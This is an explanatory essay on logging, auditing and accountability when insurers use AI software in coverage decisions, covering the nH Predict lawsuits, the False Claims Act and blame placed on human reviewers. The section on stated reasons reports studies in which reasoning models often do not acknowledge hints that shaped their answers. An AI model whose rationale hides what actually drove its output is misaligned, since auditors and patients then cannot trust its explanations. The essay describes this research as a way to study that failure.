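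Recording the version also lets software catch some mistakes before they take effect. Wu and colleagues planted five kinds of fault in 200 synthetic cases, and their system caught four of the five kinds at least 99% of the time, including plans based on outdated patient data and references to policies that don't exist. They derived the faults from the system's own checks, so it would probably catch a smaller share of real mistakes.

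General standards for AI logs are unfinished. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft on managing the identities of AI agents. The draft requires tamper-evident logs with at least seven fields. One of these is the action requested, but none covers details such as the recipient. An insurer that recorded only those fields could show that its software requested to send a letter, but not which patient it was for.

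A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers the documentation of models and datasets but leaves the documentation of whole systems to future work. An insurer that followed it would have no standard place to record that the software must wait for a clinician.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

An auditor can recalculate a traditional risk score from the saved inputs and expect the same number. Language models are harder to check because they often choose their words partly at random. Even with this randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences on the vendor's computers can change a word, which can change everything after it. The vendor may also have updated the model since the original output.

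The insurer therefore has to save the full output when the software produces it. If an auditor reruns Ortiz's case and the software now recommends approval, this doesn't show that it recommended approval in March.

Reruns are still useful for measuring how stable a recommendation is. Suppose an auditor runs the same request 100 times, and the software recommends refusal 70 times and approval 30 times. The 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the approvals are clearly too frequent to be occasional errors. The patient's recommendation depended partly on chance, and a single saved output would not show this, even if it included a confident explanation. An insurer could find such cases by running a sample of requests several times before a reviewer sees them.

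An insurer can repeat a test only while the model is available. A Medicare Advantage plan has to keep records for ten years, and a vendor is unlikely to offer the same language model for that long. To repeat a test in 2036, an insurer would need its own copy of the model, which many vendors won't provide.

Checking the language model's proposals against fixed rules can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues do this and record the exact version of the checking software, so an auditor can repeat the check. The model's proposal may still vary, and a proposal can satisfy every rule but misstate the patient's history.

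### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A log may contain a clear rationale written by the software, such as the statement in Ortiz's case that the record contained no physiotherapy. But a language model produces its rationale the same way it produces any other text, so the rationale may not necessarily describe what led to the recommendation. The software might have recommended refusal because of the hospital's name and then cited the policy.

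Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the model says so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes two such studies of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | Acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time |
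| Young, 2026 | 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with 6 types of hint | 87.5% of the working acknowledged the hints, but only 28.6% of the final answers did |

Young counted acknowledgments by searching for keywords, which is a rough method because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. The 59-point gap is still large enough to matter for logs. If an insurer saves only the final rationale, it may lose much of the evidence about what influenced the recommendation. It should also save the working if the vendor makes it available, but the Anthropic result is a reason not to treat the working as a full account either.

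*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short, rephrase it or insert mistakes. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in one step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The paper also cites evidence that models can seem faithful while leaving out key factors.

An insurer can test whether a fact influences its software by changing that fact and rerunning the case. Suppose the software recommends refusal in 70 of 100 runs with the hospital's name in the file and in 40 of 100 without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the name affects the recommendation even if it never appears in the software's rationales. This test provides better evidence than any explanation the software generates of its own behavior, though it can't show what determined the recommendation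 in a single run.

Ortiz's reasons can be misleading too. Her words closely match the software's, so she may have adopted its reason instead of forming her own. The view she recorded before seeing the output is better evidence of her own judgment.

### What logging costs

The hash chain needs little storage. Wu and colleagues' system used 48.4 megabytes for 100,000 entries and verified them in under a second. At those rates, an insurer making 10 million determinations a year, with one entry per determination, would need about 48 gigabytes for ten years of entries and could verify them all in about 11 minutes. Patients' documents take far more space. If each request has 46 scanned pages of 50 kilobytes each, ten years of requests would fill about 230 terabytes. The insurer has to keep many of these files anyway, so the additional storage depends on how many extra versions it saves.

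Privacy is a more serious concern, because a complete audit trail contains the most sensitive parts of patients' records and auditors outside the care team will read it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with links to fuller records that fewer people can open. CMS similarly requires companies to mask all but the last four characters of the patient's Medicare number in WISeR decision letters.

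*Mandato* (2026), which proposes a way to control AI agents' actions, replaces sensitive values in its log with hashes. The organization can later reveal a value and prove that it matches the hash. Hashing alone doesn't protect data that are easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match. Adding a secret random number to each value before hashing it prevents this.

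*aiAuthZ* (2026), another system for controlling AI agents, lets an organization erase the encrypted details of an old entry without breaking the chain. The hashes and the outcome remain, so anyone can see that a decision took place. But if an insurer erased the 46 pages in Ortiz's case, nobody could discover the notes on page 38. Insurers should therefore keep the inputs for as long as someone can contest or audit the determination, even if this means holding sensitive data for years.

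Logging can also change how reviewers work. If an insurer questions every review shorter than two minutes, reviewers may leave easy files open until two minutes have passed. The average time would rise without anyone catching more errors. A cluster of reviews lasting just over two minutes would reveal this, but only to someone who checked the individual times.

Pressure to work faster is probably more common than pressure to slow down, because employers can also use logged times to speed people up, as Cigna could with its monthly scorecards for medical directors.

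Insurers should keep recording review times, because without them nobody could have estimated that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. They could withhold individual times from the managers who set pay and quotas, and let auditors compare those times with how many planted errors each reviewer catches. A reviewer who works quickly and catches most of the errors may simply be good at the job, but one who misses them needs help even if her log shows that she spent a long time on each case.

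## Who answers for a wrong decision

A log can show that a reviewer never opened a page of a patient's file, but someone still has to ask why, judge the answer and correct any mistake. Patients suing over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long people need care after a hospital stay, needed a court order to get many of the records relevant to whether people or software ended their coverage.

### What accountability requires

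The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If an insurer refuses to cover an operation, the forum might be a court, a regulator or an independent appeal reviewer. The insurer's own audit team is a weaker forum, because it may work for the executives whose decisions it would have to criticize.

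Traceability means only that someone can reconstruct what happened, while legal liability means that the law can make someone pay compensation or a penalty. Either can exist without accountability. An insurer might keep complete records that no outsider sees, and a company that settles a lawsuit can pay millions without explaining anything. Accountability can also exist without liability, as when a hospital committee questions a surgeon about a death and restricts her privileges, although no court has found her negligent.

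### Does a complete log make a company accountable?

Logging every determination makes an insurer accountable only if the log is complete, an outsider can get it, there is a standard to judge it by, and the insurer faces a consequence for falling short. All four conditions can fail in the fictional case of Dr. Ortiz, who refused to approve a back operation after the software missed the patient's physiotherapy notes.

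The reviewer's log shows that she spent six minutes on the case, but it doesn't show her quota. An investigator who sees only the log may conclude that she was careless, when in fact her manager gave her too little time.

Patients receive a refusal letter but not the log. They may have to sue to see more, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did for the WISeR records.

If he gets the log, he still has to show what Ortiz should have done. Six minutes for 46 pages is less than eight seconds a page, which seems too fast, but the state laws on AI in coverage decisions set no minimum time. A rule that lists what a reviewer must consider or a promise in the insurer's contract gives him a better standard.

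The consequence of a wrong decision may also be too small to deter an insurer. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 treatments that cost $2,000 each, and patients appeal 100 of the refusals and always win. The insurer pays $200,000 and keeps $1.8 million that it owed. Going to court may not change this much, because under ERISA, patients with insurance through a private employer can generally recover the refused benefit but not damages for the harm the refusal caused, as the Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004).

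### The nH Predict lawsuits

The plaintiffs in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they also allege that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately issued another denial. They further allege that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the appeals process so that no patient could obtain a final decision to challenge in court.

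Two patients filed a similar case, *Barrows v. Humana*, in Kentucky in December 2023. According to their *Class Action Complaint*, JoAnne Barrows, who was 86, broke her leg and was told to put no weight on it for six weeks. Humana allegedly stopped paying for her rehabilitation after about two weeks, and she appealed without success. Susan Hagood allegedly had to pay over $24,000 after Humana refused to cover half of her month in a nursing facility, saying she could go home. Around the time of the refusal, an emergency department found that she had pneumonia and her condition had worsened considerably. The complaint also alleges that Humana's staff refuse to give patients and doctors their nH Predict reports on the grounds that the information is proprietary.

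Even if both accounts are accurate, they don't show that software made the decisions, because a doctor in a hurry could have ended Barrows's coverage just as early.

UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "care support tool" and says it only guides care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. UnitedHealth's Optum division told Becker's, for *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool considers a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily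 activities, and that naviHealth shares the results with caregivers to help them plan.

Even if this account is true, the tool could still have a lot of influence. If a prediction leads a coordinator to refer a patient's case on day 14 instead of day 20, the tool has affected when a doctor considers stopping payment. Staffing also limits how long a medical director can spend on each case. There are about 16 coordinators for each director, so a director would have about half an hour per case if each coordinator referred one case a day, and about six minutes if each referred five. UnitedHealth's staff numbers don't show how many cases coordinators refer.

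### Which claims survived

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. He let the plaintiffs pursue the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both rest on UnitedHealth's promise to members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care. The court can decide these claims by comparing what the company did with what it promised, without using state law to regulate Medicare.

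Patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge waived the requirement because the alleged denials and late payments would have made the process futile. As in the Cigna case, he assumed at this stage that the allegations were true.

The surviving claims are narrower than the public argument about the tool, because they depend on whether the tool or clinicians made the decisions, not on how accurate its predictions were. They also depend on a promise, so an insurer could weaken similar claims in future by promising less. Federal rules would still require a clinician to review denials made on medical grounds, but CMS is mainly responsible for enforcing them.

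In August 2025, a judge dismissed some state-law claims in the Humana case but let others proceed, including claims of breach of contract and fraud, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other, to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. Her ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, then gave the plaintiffs much of what they had asked for:

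| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Documents on nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Documents on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals |
| nH Predict | Documents that discuss or analyse it, including its goals and expected benefits, and its developers' names | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
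| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on post-acute claims and projected savings | General figures on the companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth staff |
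| Oversight | Documents from UnitedHealth's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing |
| Decision-makers | Contact details for staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, and the names of those who trained staff to use the tool | Names for every patient in the proposed class, which would involve thousands of staff |

UnitedHealth originally had until March 30. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* that the company got another month because of the volume and complexity of the records. Elkins granted a further extension in May.

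The plaintiffs now argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* replies that they object to a missing service, not the price. Elkins allowed the amendment on September 1 and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming their experts to October 14, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Before that hearing, the plaintiffs had until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients. In the same entry, the court asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines, but it didn't decide whether the tool or UnitedHealth's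 clinicians ended anyone's coverage.

### Which records could show who decided

Even if UnitedHealth stopped paying on the day the tool predicted a patient could leave, that wouldn't prove that doctors relied on the tool. If the tool is accurate, careful doctors would often choose the same day without looking at it.

Patients whose condition changed after the prediction provide a better test. Suppose that 60 of 300 patients developed an infection or had a fall after the tool made its prediction. If coverage still ended on the predicted day for 55 of them, the clinicians probably weren't deciding from the patients' current condition, but if it continued past that day for 50 of them, they probably were. The test requires dated predictions, clinical notes and coverage notices for the same patients. The order's list of decision-makers for 300 patients could help the plaintiffs find witnesses,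 but they also need the case files. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce a sample of those files, and a sample the company chose would be much less convincing than a random one.

Performance records could also help, because they should show whether the alleged target of staying within 1% of the predicted length applied to each patient or to an average across many. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would have left a coordinator almost no room for judgement. If the target was an average, a coordinator could have let one stay run longer and still met it, provided others were shorter.

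Elkins allowed requests going back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it began using nH Predict in July 2019. Her order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the change. But naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month, so its staff, policies or financial incentives, rather than the tool, could have caused the rise.

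Denial rates at rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals could help distinguish between these explanations, because naviHealth manages care there without nH Predict. If denials rose as much there as in nursing facilities, the tool would be a less likely cause. Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on those facilities because UnitedHealth doesn't use the tool in them, although the tool's absence makes them a useful comparison. The plaintiffs apparently gave her no evidence that the documents were relevant.

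Refusing the plaintiffs the source code probably does less damage to their case. They would need the code to rerun predictions and measure the tool's accuracy, but their contract claims are about who made the decision.

### Insurers, hospitals, vendors and agencies

Under 42 CFR 422.504(i), a Medicare Advantage insurer remains ultimately responsible to CMS for meeting the terms of its contract, whatever arrangements it makes with other companies. A vendor that takes on delegated work can agree to reimburse the insurer for a fine, but the insurer still has to answer to CMS.

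Access to a tool's records matters more when the insurer and the vendor are separate companies. The plaintiffs in the Minnesota case sued both naviHealth and its owner, UnitedHealth. In the Kentucky case, the plaintiffs sued only Humana, which allegedly used a tool owned by a competitor's subsidiary. Humana may not have the development records that would explain the tool. An insurer that buys software should secure the right to see the software's error rates, changes and past predictions before signing the contract, because the vendor has little reason to offer them once a patient sues.

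Patients usually have no contract with a vendor, so they may find it hard to sue one directly. Vendors can more easily be held liable under fraud law, because the False Claims Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim.

Patients who sue a hospital often have trouble getting the records. Many states let patients sue a hospital for negligently giving privileges to a dangerous surgeon, but states also keep many peer-review records confidential so that doctors will speak frankly about colleagues. A patient may therefore be unable to find out whether the review committee knew about the surgeon's earlier mistakes, or whether its software left them out of the summary.

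Government agencies answer mainly to inspectors general, legislatures and courts, and holding them to account can take years. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over its unemployment agency's false fraud findings, seven years after MiDAS stopped making such findings by itself. CMS can require corrective action from a WISeR company, but CMS chose to pay these companies for refusals, and only Congress, the courts or CMS's superiors can make it answer for that choice.

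### When a company ignores a warning

The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a company acted knowingly depends on what it knew and believed when it submitted the claim, so it can't excuse itself with a reasonable reading of the rules that it didn't hold at the time.

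A log can be strong evidence of what a company knew. Suppose an insurer's software warns that 400 diagnosis codes may lack support in the patients' charts. An employee closes all 400 warnings in one afternoon without opening a chart, and the insurer submits the codes. If 60 are wrong and each adds $3,600 to the insurer's payments, Medicare overpays by $216,000. The insurer could plausibly call this an honest mistake if there were no log, but the log lets the government argue that the insurer knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. The False Claims Act triples the damages, here to $648,000, and adds a penalty for each false claim.

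An insurer that receives a warning about a code doesn't yet know that the code is false. In this example, only 15% of the warnings are right, so the insurer would be wrong to delete all 400 codes. But if it knows that rate from past checks, it also knows that about 60 of these codes are probably unsupported. It can defend itself best by checking the charts, deleting the codes they don't support and recording why it kept the others.

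Turning the warnings off to avoid finding out about false claims is risky for an executive, because doing so could itself be evidence of deliberate ignorance. A warning can also matter after Medicare has paid. Insurers generally have 60 days to report and return an overpayment once they identify it, and knowingly keeping the money can violate the Act.

The Act does much less for patients who are wrongly refused care. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a monthly amount for each patient, so a refused scan doesn't produce a false bill. A whistleblower could argue that the insurer lied to Medicare about following its rules, but that is usually harder to prove. An insurer therefore faces less legal risk from a logged warning that its software is refusing too many scans than from a warning that the software is adding too many diagnoses.

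### What prosecutors and the inspector general ask

The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, updated in September 2024, lists questions for prosecutors who are deciding whether to charge a company and how severely to penalize it. The questions on AI include:

- whether the company has assessed the legal risks of using it
- whether controls keep it reliable and limit it to its intended purposes
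- what baseline of human decision-making the company compares it with
- how the company monitors and enforces accountability for its use
- how it trains employees to use it

The question about a baseline is the most demanding, because a company needs to know how well people do the same work without the software. Saying that a person reviews every case isn't enough. The guidance sets no acceptable error rate, and prosecutors ask these questions only after they suspect a crime.

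The HHS inspector general's *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) is voluntary and isn't specifically about AI, but its advice applies to companies that use AI. It recommends assessing compliance risks at least once a year and having the compliance officer report to the chief executive or the board, independently of the legal and finance departments. This independence helps if the compliance officer finds that using a profitable piece of software breaks the rules. The guidance also advises companies to "follow the money", that is, to understand how payment arrangements encourage misconduct. In utilization management, this would include asking whether a vendor earns more when it refuses care.

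### Does the reviewer take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually with confusing information. Much of the criticism focused on their mistakes, although the automation had given them little practice at flying in such conditions.

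Suppose a claims reviewer handles 80 files a day for 220 days a year, the software is wrong in 4% of them, and she catches 40% of its errors. She will sign about 420 wrong recommendations that year. If one of them seriously harms a patient, the company can produce a log with her name on it and call the case an individual failure. It could do the same to almost any reviewer working under those conditions.

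People who favor naming a responsible person reply that people check more carefully when they know they will have to justify their work. Some evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students doing a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Naming someone also gives the patient's doctor a person to call and makes it harder for a company to blame "the system" for a refusal that a particular person could have stopped.

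But students in an experiment don't have a quota to meet. Making Ortiz responsible may lead her to open page 38 if she has time, but it can't give her more time. It could even make her less willing to challenge the software, because she can put part of the blame on the software if she accepts a wrong recommendation, but must take all of it if she rejects a right one. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to accept what the software recommends.

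The fairest way to divide responsibility is to ask what each person could have changed. An insurer could test this by giving the same file to other qualified reviewers, with the same software and six minutes. If most of them find the physiotherapy notes, Ortiz should explain why she didn't. If most of them miss the notes too, the executive who set the workload should explain instead, and the log should include that executive's name.
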